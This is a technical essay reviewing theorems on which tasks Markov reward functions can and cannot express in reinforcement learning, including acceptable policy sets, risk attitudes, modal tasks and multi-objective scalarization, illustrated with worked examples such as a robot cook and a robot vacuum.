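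If a family accepts every menu except PP, a Markov reward can capture that preference under the looser test but not under the strict one. A reward of 1 for soup and 0 for pasta passes the looser test, with returns of 2 for SS, 4/3 for SP, 2/3 for PS and 0 for PP. The strict test requires the three acceptable menus to have equal returns, and by the equation above, PP must then have the same return.

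### Why acceptable policies must be neighbours

The equation assumes that the robot's cooking doesn't affect which meal comes next. Abel and colleagues point out that the two-state example remains impossible under any transition probabilities and any discount factor. An idea from another of their proofs shows why.

Two policies are *neighbours* if they differ in exactly one state. By the *policy improvement theorem*, any policy that isn't optimal in every state has a neighbour that does better from some state and no worse from any other. Suppose some reward ranks SP and PS above SS and PP. The only neighbours of SP are SS and PP, and both do worse, so SP is optimal in every state. The same is true of PS. But then both dishes are optimal at both meals, which makes SS and PP optimal too, contradicting the assumption.

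This argument works for any number of states. If two policies differ in two or more states, no reward can make them the only acceptable ones. Abel and colleagues write that such examples "likely exist" whenever there are at least two states and two actions, and by this argument they do.

Abel and Ho restate the theorem informally as a claim about every finite environment, which is slightly too strong. In an environment with one state, a policy is a choice of action, so a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others realizes any set of policies Alice might choose. Their version is true if we exclude environments with only one state or only one action.

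Tasks often fail in this way when they let the agent choose between options but require it to stick to its choice. Abel and colleagues give the example of a robot that should go all the way around a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. If both policies are optimal, both directions are optimal in every square of the circuit. A policy that moves clockwise in one square and counterclockwise in the next is then also optimal, although it would keep the robot moving back and forth between those two squares forever. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and a Markov reward can't depend on that.

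They also consider a robot that should always move in the same direction. The four acceptable policies (always left, always right, always up and always down) differ in every square, so no reward realizes the set. This failure matters in practice if runs can start in any square. A reward that makes all four policies optimal must then make every direction optimal everywhere, so a robot that wanders aimlessly does as well as one that goes straight.

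If every run starts in the same square in the middle of the grid and moves never fail, a reward can distinguish a robot that goes straight from one that turns along the way. It could give 1 for any move from the starting square, 1 for continuing outwards along the row or column through that square, and 0 for everything else. Only a robot that goes straight gets 1 on every step. This reward still doesn't realize the task, because a robot that goes straight but would turn in some square it never visits gets the same return as the four acceptable policies.

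### Choices the agent never faces

Abel and colleagues give a second two-state example in which this is the only problem, and we can adapt it to the robot vacuum. Suppose the owner wants the vacuum to stay on the dock and, if it were ever on the floor, to move back. Starting from the dock, this policy produces the same run as one that also stays on the dock but would stay on the floor and clean if it were there. Every reward therefore gives the two policies the same return, so no reward can make the first one better.

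This seems a much weaker objection to the reward hypothesis than the family's menu. Bowling and colleagues reply that the example violates their assumption about how to compare policies, which implies that policies producing the same lottery over trajectories are equally good. Pitis has an axiom to the same effect. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) also sets such cases aside, calling a set of acceptable policies consistent only if it never includes one policy and excludes another that behaves identically.

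The owner might still care what the vacuum would do on the floor, perhaps because a child sometimes carries it there. If so, the environment should include some chance of starting on the floor. Abel and colleagues note that we can add a new starting state that leads to the others with any probabilities we choose. A reward of 1 for staying on the dock and for moving off the floor then makes the owner's policy the only optimal one. Changing the start doesn't help the family, because no reward works for them no matter where the runs begin.

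Bowling and colleagues trace the family's problem to their fifth axiom, Temporal γ-indifference. The family prefers pasta for dinner after soup for lunch, and soup for dinner after pasta for lunch. Under the axiom, lunch can weaken the family's preference between two dinners but can't reverse it, so the family would have to prefer pasta to soup for dinner and also soup to pasta. Bowling and colleagues mention only one of the two possible lunches, but the contradiction requires both. Adding a record of lunch to the state would remove the problem.

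Miura suggests instead that such tasks violate Independence. The two diagnoses are compatible because they rest on different descriptions of the outcomes. If a coin flip decides between SP and PS, each dish has an even chance of appearing at each meal. The same is true if the coin decides between SS and PP. If we record only how often each dish appears at each meal, the two coin flips are the same lottery, and the family can't prefer both options in one flip to both options in the other without violating Independence. If we record whole days, the lotteries differ, since the flip between SP and PS never repeats a dish. The preference is then compatible with Independence and violates only the axiom about time.

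### Finding a reward or proving that none exists

Abel and colleagues also provide algorithms that take an environment and a task and either find a suitable reward or establish that there is none. They use *linear programming*, a standard method for finding the best numbers that satisfy a list of linear constraints. It applies here because a policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards:

V(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) R(s, a)

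The weight ρ(s, a) is the average number of times that π takes action a in state s, with later occasions discounted as usual. We can calculate the weights from the environment and the policy, so only the rewards are unknown. For the family's four menus, with γ = 1/2, the weights are:

| Policy | Soup at lunch | Pasta at lunch | Soup at dinner | Pasta at dinner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 4/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
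| PS | 0 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| SS | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| PP | 0 | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Each time Alice ranks one policy above another, the program requires the better policy's return to exceed the other's by at least a margin ε. Each tie becomes an equation. The program then looks for the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is positive, those rewards realize the task, and otherwise no rewards do. (The rewards also need an upper and a lower limit, which the published pseudocode omits. Without limits, doubling all the rewards would double ε, and there would be no largest value.)

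In the table, the rows for SP and PS add up to the same totals as the rows for SS and PP. If we add the constraints V(SP) ≥ V(SS) + ε and V(PS) ≥ V(PP) + ε, the returns cancel and leave 0 ≥ 2ε. So ε can't be positive, and no Markov reward reproduces the family's task.

Miura gives a geometric version of this test, which treats each row of the table as a point in space. The *convex hull* of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. Miura proves that some reward puts every good policy at or above a threshold and every bad one below it exactly when the convex hulls of the good and bad points don't overlap. For the family, each hull is a line segment, and the two segments cross at their midpoints, so no such reward exists. The threshold is the looser standard, since the good policies need not be optimal. The result also covers policies that randomize.

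The main difficulty for the algorithm is that there are far too many policies to compare one by one. Twenty states and three actions give about 3.5 billion deterministic policies. Abel and colleagues prove that it's enough to require every acceptable policy to beat the unacceptable *neighbours* of acceptable policies, meaning those that differ from an acceptable policy in only one state. From any unacceptable policy, a series of improvements, each changing the action in one state, leads to an optimal policy. The optimal policy must be acceptable, because a similar series starting from an acceptable policy could only leave the acceptable set through a neighbour, which would do worse. So the series from the unacceptable policy must enter the acceptable set. The last policy before it enters is a neighbour that does worse than every acceptable policy, and the starting policy does no better than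 that neighbour.

In an environment of this size, each policy has only 40 neighbours. (The published proof leaves the number of states out of this count, but the correct count is still small enough for the argument to work.) The algorithm therefore runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. But the input includes Alice's description of the task, so the calculation is quick if she lists two acceptable policies and too slow to be practical if she ranks all 3.5 billion. She also has to supply the transition probabilities, which designers often don't know.

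Abel, Dabney and colleagues suggest in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* that the algorithms are also useful when they find no reward. A designer can take this result as a warning that the states leave out something the task depends on, such as what the family had for lunch.

Abel and colleagues tested a reward from their algorithm on the textbook grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slips sideways on 35% of its moves. Alice accepts two very cautious policies. Under both, the agent never heads towards the fire, or past it from a neighbouring square, but keeps moving in a safe direction until a slip carries it forward. Over 50 runs, Q-learning, a simple learning algorithm, quickly found one of these policies from the computed reward. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on policies that were, on average, slightly different,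 so a designer who wanted this much caution wouldn't have got it from the usual reward. As Abel and colleagues acknowledge, the two rewards convey different objectives, so this doesn't mean that the computed reward is better.

Reward design is much harder if Alice can't choose the rewards freely. Abel and colleagues prove that if every reward must be 0 or 1, deciding whether a suitable reward exists for a policy ordering is *NP-hard*, so a fast general method would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found one. The proof translates a well-known logic puzzle into a question about rewards. The puzzle is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause, such as "x or y or z", is true.

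For each variable, the environment has two end states, one for true and one for false. One action leads to either of them with equal probability. Alice ranks this action strictly between one that returns 0 and one that returns 1, so exactly one of the two end states must have a reward of 1. The clause "x or y or z" becomes an action that leads to one of the three matching end states, each with equal probability. Alice ranks it above the action that returns 0, so at least one of the three must have a reward of 1. Rewards that fit Alice's ranking therefore give a solution to the puzzle.

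### One task in several environments

Alice may want a single reward for several environments with the same states and actions. She can combine the constraints from all of them into one linear program, which will find such a reward if one exists. It may not exist, even if the task has a suitable reward in each environment separately (Abel and colleagues, Theorem 4.7).

In one example, each run begins in a state that leads to s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. Alice wants the agent to take action a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂. In the first environment, a₁ keeps the agent where it is and a₂ moves it to the other state, so an acceptable policy always ends up in s₁. In the second environment, a₁ moves the agent and a₂ keeps it where it is, so an acceptable policy always ends up in s₂. A reward that depends only on the state has to favour s₁ in the first environment and s₂ in the second, so no single reward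 of this kind works in both.

Abel and colleagues take this to mean, intuitively, that Alice must know precisely which environment Bob will inhabit. Their proof doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because it excludes rewards that depend on the action. A reward of 1 for a₁ in s₁ and for a₂ in s₂, and 0 otherwise, works in both environments. The same approach works for any set of policies that passes the strict test in each environment, provided every policy can reach every state. The acceptable policies are then exactly those that take only permitted actions in each state, as we saw earlier for optimal policies, so penalizing all other actions singles them out in every environment.

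Abel and colleagues suspect that similar failures exist for rewards that do depend on the action. They are right about policy orderings, as the robot cook shows. Suppose another family likes SS best and PP least, and is indifferent between SP and PS. With γ = 1/2, lunches have a total weight of 4/3 and dinners 2/3, so the tie requires soup's advantage over pasta to be twice as large at dinner as at lunch. In a second environment, there is one lunch and every later meal is a dinner. The weights are then 1 for lunch and 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1 for dinner, so the tie requires soup's advantage to be the same at both meals. Each environment has a suitable reward, but a single reward could meet both requirements only if soup had no advantage at either meal, and then SS and PP would be tied too.

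### How often random tasks fail

Abel and colleagues also ran an experiment to estimate how often no Markov reward reproduces a set of acceptable policies. For each data point, they ran their algorithm on 200 random sets. Each set usually contained two policies, and the environments usually had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and random transition probabilities. They varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the number of acceptable policies, how random the transitions were, and how much the acceptable policies differed.

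Under nearly all of these conditions, some of the sets had no suitable reward. More sets passed the looser test than the strict one. The share that passed fell as the sets grew larger and, most strikingly, as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Abel and colleagues caution that the trends probably depend on the environments they chose.

They interpret the results as evidence that inexpressible tasks are not found only in "manufactured corner cases". But most random sets of policies would fail for reasons that have little to do with what anyone wants. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, and each has 8 neighbours, which differ from it in exactly one state. Two different policies drawn at random therefore have a 90% chance of not being neighbours, and no reward can make two such policies the only acceptable ones. This also explains why sets of very different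 policies were so often inexpressible.

People usually want some result, such as a clean floor, and accept any policy that achieves it, whereas the tasks in the experiment were random sets of policies. Designers also choose the states with the task in mind, whereas the states in the experiment had no meaning. Both differences could make real tasks easier to express than random ones. But some ordinary wishes have the same structure as the impossible examples. For example, a town might not mind whether its delivery robots keep to the left or to the right, as long as each robot always keeps to the same side. To find out how common such wishes are, we would need a sample of tasks that people actually want done, which random environments can't provide.

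## Attitudes to risk and tasks about what remains possible

We can learn little from random tasks about how often people want something that no reward can express, but the desires to avoid risk and to keep options open are certainly common. Skalse and Abate prove limits on how a Markov reward can represent each.

### Making an agent more cautious

Most people would rather have $900,000 for certain than an even chance of $2,000,000 or nothing, although the gamble pays more on average. The usual explanation is that the second million does them less good than the first. Economists model this with a *concave* utility function, which rises more and more slowly as the amount grows. We can apply such a function to the return G of a trajectory and rank policies by the average utility instead of the average return. Four functions are standard, each with a positive number α that sets its shape:

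- exponential: 1 − exp(−αG)
- power: (G^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α), for α other than 1
- logarithmic: ln G, which takes the place of the power function when α = 1
- quadratic: G − αG², for returns up to 1/(2α), where it stops rising

Suppose the vacuum's owner has an exponential utility with α = 1, and the flap jams half the time. Trying to settle on the floor has an expected return of 2/3, but its average utility is about −0.33, compared with 0 for sitting on the dock. The owner would therefore prefer the vacuum to stay on the dock, but a vacuum that maximizes expected return under the original reward will try to settle on the floor.

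Raising the penalty for leaving the dock from 1 to 2 would correct this by lowering the expected return of settling to −2/3, but it would also change comparisons that involve no risk. Suppose the flap always opens, and the vacuum goes out, cleans for one step, comes back and stays on the dock. This run is better than sitting under the original reward, where it returns −1 + 3/2 = 1/2, but worse under the new one, where it returns −1/2. The owner dislikes only the risk and still wants that step of cleaning when it is certain.

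Theorem 2 of Skalse and Abate implies that every such remedy has a cost of this kind. Take two Markov reward functions with the same fixed discount factor of at least 0.5, and suppose that their returns, G₁ and G₂, rank all trajectories in the same order. Then there are numbers a and b, with b positive, such that

G₁ = bG₂ + a

for every trajectory. Changing the scale or adding a constant doesn't affect any choice between gambles, so the two rewards also agree about every risk. A designer who wants more caution must therefore change the order of some sure outcomes. The four standard utilities keep the order of sure outcomes but bend the scale. Skalse and Abate conclude that no Markov reward has a return equal to any of them, unless the original return is the same for every trajectory.

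### Time in place of chance

To prove the theorem, let w and b be the steps with the lowest and highest rewards under the first reward function, and consider trajectories made up only of these two steps. The return depends on how much of the total discounted weight, 1 + γ + γ² + …, falls on b. When γ is at least 0.5, each weight is no larger than the sum of all the later ones, so b's share can be any fraction. To reach a target fraction, we go through the positions in the trajectory in order and choose b whenever the position's weight is no larger than the weight b still needs.

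Repeating any other step m forever gives a return between those of repeating w and repeating b, so some trajectory of w's and b's has the same return. The second reward function ranks trajectories in the same order, so it must also give these two trajectories equal returns. Its reward for m must therefore be the same weighted average of its rewards for w and b as in the first. Since this holds for every step, the two reward functions differ only by a scale and a shift.

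For example, let γ = 1/2 and suppose three steps have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Repeating the middle step forever returns 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, and so does a single reward of 2 followed by zeros. If a second reward function gives these steps 0, x and y, keeping the tie requires y = 2x. A designer therefore can't make large rewards count for less by using 0, 1 and 1.5, because that would break the tie.

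This is much like von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction of a utility function, except that it divides time between the best and worst steps instead of using a gamble. Skalse and Abate give a more geometric version of the argument.

They were unsure whether the theorem needs a lower limit on γ, but it does. With γ = 0.2, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 rank all trajectories in the same order as rewards of 0, 1 and 3, because in both cases the first step where two trajectories differ outweighs everything after it. That first difference is at least 1, while later differences, after discounting, add up to at most 0.5 under the first set of rewards and 0.75 under the second. Yet no scale and shift turns one set of returns into the other. The limit matters little in practice because γ is typically at least 0.9.

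A more important assumption is that the two rewards agree about *all* sequences of steps, including impossible ones, such as a vacuum moving off its dock on every step without ever moving back. Skalse and Abate point out that the theorem can fail if we consider only possible sequences. Their example is a tree-shaped environment, in which only one route leads to each state and the original rewards stop once a run reaches the end of a branch. The last step then identifies the whole route, so the designer can give no reward until that step and then give any function of the original return, scaled up to cancel the discount.

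Skalse and Abate set this exception aside because the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and the reward would not produce the same behaviour in a different environment. Both objections are fair for a reward written out branch by branch, but they are weaker if the state includes a running total of past rewards, which serves much the same purpose in any environment.

### Exponential utility without a fixed discount

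Theorem 2 compares rewards that share a fixed discount, but the Markov Reward Theorem allows the discount to vary from step to step. This makes a large difference for exponential utility. Suppose the original rewards are never negative and are added up without discounting, and let v(h) = 1 − exp(−αG(h)) be the utility of a trajectory h. If we put a step t with reward r in front of h, the utility becomes

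v(t·h) = 1 − exp(−αr) exp(−αG(h)) = (1 − exp(−αr)) + exp(−αr) v(h)

The exponential utility 1 − exp(−αR), where R is the total reward, has the form in the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). For a step whose original reward is r, the new reward is 1 − exp(−αr) and the new discount is exp(−αr), so both depend only on that step. With α = 1 and two steps that each have an original reward of 1, each step has a new reward of 0.632 and a discount of 0.368. The total is 0.632 + 0.368 × 0.632 = 0.865, which equals 1 − exp(−2).

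We can think of each original reward as a ticket in a draw for a single prize. With α = 1, a reward of 1 gives a 63% chance of winning, and a second reward of 1 gives another 63% chance if the first ticket lost, so the overall chance is 86.5%. An agent that maximizes its chance of winning makes the same choices as one with exponential utility. Later rewards count for less because the agent may have won already.

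If an original reward r is negative, exp(−αr) is greater than 1, so a loss makes everything after it matter more. The Markov Reward Theorem excludes multipliers greater than 1, but Pitis's framework allows them.

This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result about exponential utility, which concerns discounted returns. With a fixed discount inside G, adding a step before a trajectory also shrinks all the returns that follow, so the calculation above no longer holds. Skalse and Abate illustrate caution with a choice between a sure reward of 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. With α = 0.05, the sure reward has a utility of 0.221 and the gamble 0.212, so the agent should take the sure reward. If one step with no reward is added before both options, with γ = 1/2, the returns of 5 and 11 fall to 2.5 and 5.5. The utilities become 0.118 for the sure reward and 0.120 for the gamble, so the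 agent should gamble.

Delaying both options equally has reversed the preference between them, which violates both Memorylessness and Temporal γ-indifference. Under exponential utility, people are more willing to gamble when the stakes are small, and discounting makes later stakes smaller. So whether a reward can represent this kind of caution depends on where we allow discounting and whether the discount may vary from step to step.

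### What dynamic programming can optimize

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, arrive at exponential utility from a different starting point. *Dynamic programming* is a standard method for finding the best policy in a known environment. It starts with the last step, finds the best action in each state, and works backwards, treating the later choices as settled. Marthe and colleagues consider undiscounted runs of a fixed length and ask which features of the distribution of returns this method can maximize exactly. Among features that vary continuously with the distribution, the answer is only the average and the exponential utilities, which include risk-seeking versions with a negative α. (Any other feature that works must rank distributions in the same way as one of these.)

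They first prove that two properties are necessary, Independence and what they call the *Translation property*. Independence is necessary because the best action in one state must not depend on what would have happened in another. The Translation property means that adding the same amount to every possible return must not reverse a preference. It is necessary because the backward calculation chooses later actions without knowing how much reward the agent has already collected.

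Independence and continuity together imply that there is some utility function f. Now consider a coin flip between 0 and h, and let φ(h) be the sure amount that is exactly as good. By the Translation property, the same must hold if we add x to every outcome:

½f(x) + ½f(x + h) = f(x + φ(h))

Differentiating this twice with respect to h and setting h = 0 shows that f″(x) is a constant multiple of f′(x). Only straight lines and exponentials have this property.

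With logarithmic utility, an agent's choice can depend on the rewards it has already collected. A coin flip between 1 and 4 is exactly as good as a sure 2, because ln 1 + ln 4 = 2 ln 2, so an agent with no earlier reward should prefer a sure 2.2 to the coin flip. If the agent has already collected 5, its total would be 7.2 with the sure amount and 6 or 9 with the coin flip. The coin flip is then as good as a sure total of √54, or about 7.35, so the agent should choose it. Skalse and Abate give this dependence on past rewards as the intuition behind their theorem. The intuition holds for logarithmic, power and quadratic utilities, but not for undiscounted exponential utility, where past rewards multiply exp(−αG) by the same factor for every option and so never affect the choice.

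The Translation property is Memorylessness applied to total rewards, because putting the same step before two lotteries adds that step's reward to every return. The same utilities therefore satisfy both properties.

Marthe and colleagues also prove that keeping track of more information about future returns doesn't help. *Distributional reinforcement learning* estimates the whole distribution of returns instead of just the average, but the only continuous features it can optimize exactly are the ones that ordinary dynamic programming could already handle. This rules out the average of the worst 5% of returns, a widely used measure of risk. The median isn't continuous in the required sense, but it fails too because it violates Independence. Calculating a feature for a given policy is easier than finding the policy that maximizes it. For example, dynamic programming can calculate the variance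 of a given policy's return exactly.

Marthe and colleagues note that exponential utility loses its special status under a fixed discount. Chung and Sobel's 1987 method can still optimize it, but has to use a different utility at each step. At step h, counting from 0, the agent should act as if its α were αγ^h, so it becomes less cautious over time. (Marthe and colleagues print the exponent as −h, which would make the agent more cautious.) In the choice between a sure 5 and a gamble on 11, for example, the agent should refuse the gamble at step 0 and accept it at step 1. The best policy therefore depends on the time as well as the state, which a Markov reward with a fixed discount never requires.

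### Penalizing variance

A different way to discourage risk is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the average return. Bowling and colleagues describe a case where this leads to a policy that no Markov reward favours. An agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance, and then chooses between a second reward of 0 and one of 1. With equal chances, no discounting and a penalty of 3 times the variance, its four deterministic options are:

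| Second reward | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Mean − 3 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Same as the first | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Opposite of the first | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward. If the state doesn't record that reward, this policy isn't stationary. Under any Markov reward, some stationary policy is at least as good as every other policy, so no Markov reward can make choosing the opposite the only best policy. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to their fifth axiom and say that adding the missing information to the state overcomes it.

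This is right about the best policy, but the full ordering also violates Independence. A sure 1 scores 1 and a sure 0 scores 0, so the sure 1 is preferred. Suppose each option is replaced with a coin flip that gives that option on heads and 0 on tails. The sure 1 becomes an even chance of 1 or 0, which scores 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25. The sure 0 is unchanged and still scores 0, so the preference reverses. A longer memory can't fix this, because no utility function represents these preferences, even one that depends on the whole trajectory.

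The problem arises even if the agent makes only one choice, between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0. A policy that picks 1 with probability p has a score of p − 3p(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p. This falls from 0 at p = 0 to −1/3 at p = 1/3, and rises to 1 at p = 1. Under an ordinary reward, the expected return is linear in p, so it can't fall and then rise.

Few people probably have the preferences this objective describes. It favours a sure 0 over an even chance of 1 or 0, even though the gamble never yields less. In the table, the best policy gives up a reward of 1 half the time, solely to make its total predictable. An agent with exponential utility would always take the second reward of 1. When returns are normally distributed, exponential utility ranks options by their mean minus α/2 times their variance, so α = 6 has the same effect as a penalty of 3 without violating Independence.

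Someone might still have a good reason to want a predictable total, such as a supplier contracted to make exactly one delivery, but they would then care about how far the total is from the target. The utility −(G − 1)² expresses this preference and satisfies Independence, although a Markov reward could represent it only if the state recorded the total so far.

### Staying able to return

Some instructions concern what an agent could do, as well as what it does. Skalse and Abate give the example "you should always be *able* to return to the start state", which an agent can follow without ever going back. They call such instructions *modal* tasks, after the philosophical distinction between categorical facts, such as that the Eiffel Tower is brown, and modal facts, such as that it could have been another colour.

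An ordinary reward depends on the state s and the action a. A *modal reward function* also depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which Skalse and Abate write as τ, so it has the form R(s, a, τ). It might give 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which the agent can't get back to the start.

Such a task can be useful when the environment changes. Suppose engineers train a robot in a simulator where it slips less easily than it does in reality. A robot that has learned only to avoid falling might walk along the edge of a staircase, because this looks safe in the simulator. A robot that has learned to avoid any state from which it *could* quickly fall will stay farther from the edge. Skalse and Abate also see research on preventing harmful side effects as an attempt to specify tasks of this kind.

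Their Theorem 3 shows that in any given environment, some ordinary reward gives the same policy ordering as the modal one. To find it, we fill in the environment's transition probabilities in the modal reward, which leaves a function of s and a. The theorem also shows that no single ordinary reward gives the right ordering in *every* environment, unless the modal task is *vacuous*. A vacuous task is defined as one for which such a reward exists, so this second part is true by definition, and the substantive step is to show that particular tasks aren't vacuous.

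Suppose the robot vacuum's flap opens both ways in one house but locks behind the vacuum in another. The owner wants clean floors but doesn't want the vacuum to get stuck away from its dock. Going out and staying on the floor is then better than sitting on the dock in the first house, but worse in the second. A vacuum that stays on the floor never uses the flap again, so its trajectory is the same in both houses. A vacuum that sits on the dock also has the same trajectory in both. Every ordinary reward therefore ranks the two policies the same way in both houses, and must be wrong in at least one of them.

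This failure arises because the owner's wish doesn't fit Bowling and colleagues' definition of a goal, which leaves out the environment. The wish violates none of the five axioms, and lifting the Markov restriction wouldn't help, because even a reward that depended on the entire past would be the same in both houses. The wish would fit the definition if the vacuum could see whether the flap had a latch, since the trajectories in the two houses would then differ.

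### Whether modal tasks show that rewards are inadequate

Skalse and Abate argue that having a suitable reward for each environment isn't enough. A designer writing a reward for the task of always being able to return to the start would have to list every state from which the start is reachable. They think this defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let people specify tasks for environments they don't know. They write that a method that requires a model of the environment is "arguably not an RL method".

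This objection is strongest for a robot that will work in many different homes. It is weaker for a robot trained in a simulator, where the designer may have access to the transition probabilities and a simple search can find the reachable states.

Skalse and Abate themselves also weaken the objection in an appendix that outlines how an agent could learn modal tasks without a model. The agent learns a side task alongside its main one. For the instruction about returning, the side task gives a reward of 1 for entering the start state, with a discount factor close to 1. The highest return available from a state, V, is then positive if the agent can get back to the start state from there and 0 if it can't. The agent estimates V by trial and error and multiplies its main reward by tanh(V), which is 0 when V is 0 and approaches 1 as V grows. As the estimates improve, the combined reward converges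 to an ordinary Markov reward for that environment.

For the instruction about staying away from danger, the side task gives a reward of 1 for entering an unsafe state and has a discount factor of 0.7. The agent subtracts V from its main reward. If entering an unsafe state ends the run, the penalty is 1 when the agent is one step from danger, 0.7 at two steps, and 0.04 at ten steps.

Skalse and Abate expect this method to find the best policy when there are few enough states to list, but they don't prove or test this. In the formula for returning, multiplying by 0 removes penalties as well as rewards. In the house where the flap locks, a vacuum that gets stuck on the floor would have a return of 0, the same as one that sits on the dock. If sitting on the dock had a negative reward, getting stuck would give a higher return than staying there. An explicit penalty for states with no way back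 would avoid this.

Learning poses another problem. The vacuum can only find out that the flap locks by going through it and trying to return, and then someone has to carry it back to the dock. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* studies a related problem, in which an agent doesn't observe its reward directly but can estimate it through experiments that may reduce that reward. The vacuum's experiment breaks the rule that it should always be able to return. Any learner that doesn't know which way the flap opens would have this problem, however its owner expressed the task.

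Skalse and Abate conclude that reward functions mostly cannot capture modal tasks satisfactorily. That seems right if the designer must fix the reward before knowing anything about the environment, but too strong for reward in general. Once the designer or the agent knows which states allow a return, an ordinary Markov reward can express the task exactly. Knowing the environment does not make this possible for the family that refuses to eat the same dish twice in a day.

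## Several objectives and why only weighted sums survive

Bowling and colleagues describe a self-driving taxi that should be safe, punctual and energy-efficient. The obvious way to combine these aims is to write a reward function for each, multiply each by a weight and add them up. If saving a minute adds 1 to the total reward and using a kilowatt-hour subtracts 5, the taxi should use an extra kilowatt-hour whenever this saves more than five minutes, whether it is running early or late. Many sensible ways of balancing aims have no such constant exchange rate.

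### The theorem about weighted sums

Skalse and Abate consider an environment with several reward functions, R₁ to Rₖ, that share a discount factor. Let Jᵢ(π) be the expected return of policy π under Rᵢ. An *objective* is any rule that ranks all stationary policies using only these k returns. The problem is *scalarizable* if a single reward function ranks the policies in the same order, with the same states, actions, transition probabilities, starting states and discount factor. Theorem 1 of their paper is that if any reward function does this, then a weighted sum does:

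R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a)

A designer who has ruled out every choice of weights therefore has no reason to try another kind of formula. Some weights may be zero or negative because, as defined, an objective need not favour a policy that does better under every reward.

The proof treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are its discounted visit counts, the same weights that Abel and colleagues use in their linear programs. The return under any reward function is a linear function of this point. If two policies have the same return under each of R₁ to Rₖ, the objective must rank them equally because it depends only on those returns. The single reward R must therefore also give them equal returns.

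The points for all the policies fill a solid region, so from a point inside it we can move a short distance in any direction that the environment allows. If a move changes none of the k returns, it can't change the return under R either. It follows by linear algebra that the return under R is a weighted sum of the k returns, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. (The published proof assumes that the region excludes its own boundary, which is wrong, but the argument only needs a starting point inside.)

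### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a similar result about groups of people. He assumed that each member's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the group's do too. He also assumed *Pareto indifference*, which means that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Under these assumptions, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

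In Skalse and Abate's version, the reward functions replace the members, and Pareto indifference is part of the definition of an objective. Harsanyi's theorem assumes finitely many outcomes and applies Pareto indifference to every lottery over them. A decision process may have infinitely many trajectories, and its policies produce only some of the possible lotteries. Skalse and Abate note that Harsanyi's theorem can fail under these conditions, so they needed a separate proof.

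Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, points out that Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Suppose one person is 90% sure that it will rain tomorrow and another is 90% sure that it won't. Both prefer a bet that gives 10 units of utility to whoever is right, and nothing to the other, over a sure 6 each, because each expects 9 from the bet. But the bet gives them 10 in total whatever the weather, and the sure option gives them 12, so an equally weighted sum favours the option that both reject.

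### Worst cases and thresholds

Suppose a robot delivers one parcel of food a day, to either the north village or the south village. There is one state. Going north gives a reward of (1, 0) and going south gives (0, 1), where the first number is for the north and the second for the south. With γ = 1/2, a robot that goes north with probability p each day has expected returns of 2p for the north and 2(1 − p) for the south.

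The *MaxMin* objective ranks policies by the lower of the two returns. The best policy is an even mixture, p = 1/2, which gives each village an expected return of 1. A weighted sum has an expected return of 2pw₁ + 2(1 − p)w₂, which is linear in p. If w₁ is larger, the best policy is to always go north, and if w₂ is larger, it is to always go south. If the weights are equal, every value of p is equally good, including those that leave one village with nothing. Every reward function in this environment is such a weighted sum, so no Markov reward makes the even mixture the only best policy.

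MaxMin violates Independence here. Always going north and always going south both score 0, so under Independence a coin flip between them would also score 0. But the coin flip has an expected return of 1 for each village, so its MaxMin score is 1.

Skalse and Abate prove that MaxMin is never scalarizable unless one reward gives the lowest return for every policy, in which case MaxMin depends only on that reward. They overlook one other exception. If R₂ is twice R₁ and some policies have positive returns while others have negative ones, R₁ gives the lower return for some policies and R₂ for others, but MaxMin still ranks all the policies as R₁ does.

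Another of their objectives, *MaxSat*, counts how many rewards reach a given threshold. (Their printed definition mistakenly gives a lower rank to policies that reach more thresholds.) If each village needs a return of at least 0.8, the robot reaches both thresholds when p is between 0.4 and 0.6, and only one otherwise. The score jumps from 1 to 2 at p = 0.4, whereas an expected return changes gradually with p. MaxSat is therefore unscalarizable whenever some policies reach one of the thresholds and others miss it.

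This proof depends on the ranking including randomized policies. If the ranking covers only deterministic policies, a Markov reward can sometimes produce separate tiers, as it did for the vacuum owner who accepted settling or sitting but not shuttling. A designer who deploys only deterministic policies may therefore be able to express a threshold that Skalse and Abate classify as unscalarizable.

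Memory never improves on the best stationary policy if an objective depends only on expected returns, as MaxMin does. Szepesvári (2020) explains why in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. Under any policy, with or without memory, the discounted visits to each state are divided among the actions in some proportions. A stationary policy that chooses actions at random in those proportions has the same discounted visit counts, and therefore the same expected returns. This conflicts with a different intuition that Skalse and Abate offer for their results. They suggest that the best policy under MaxMin may need memory because the best choice may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already collected.

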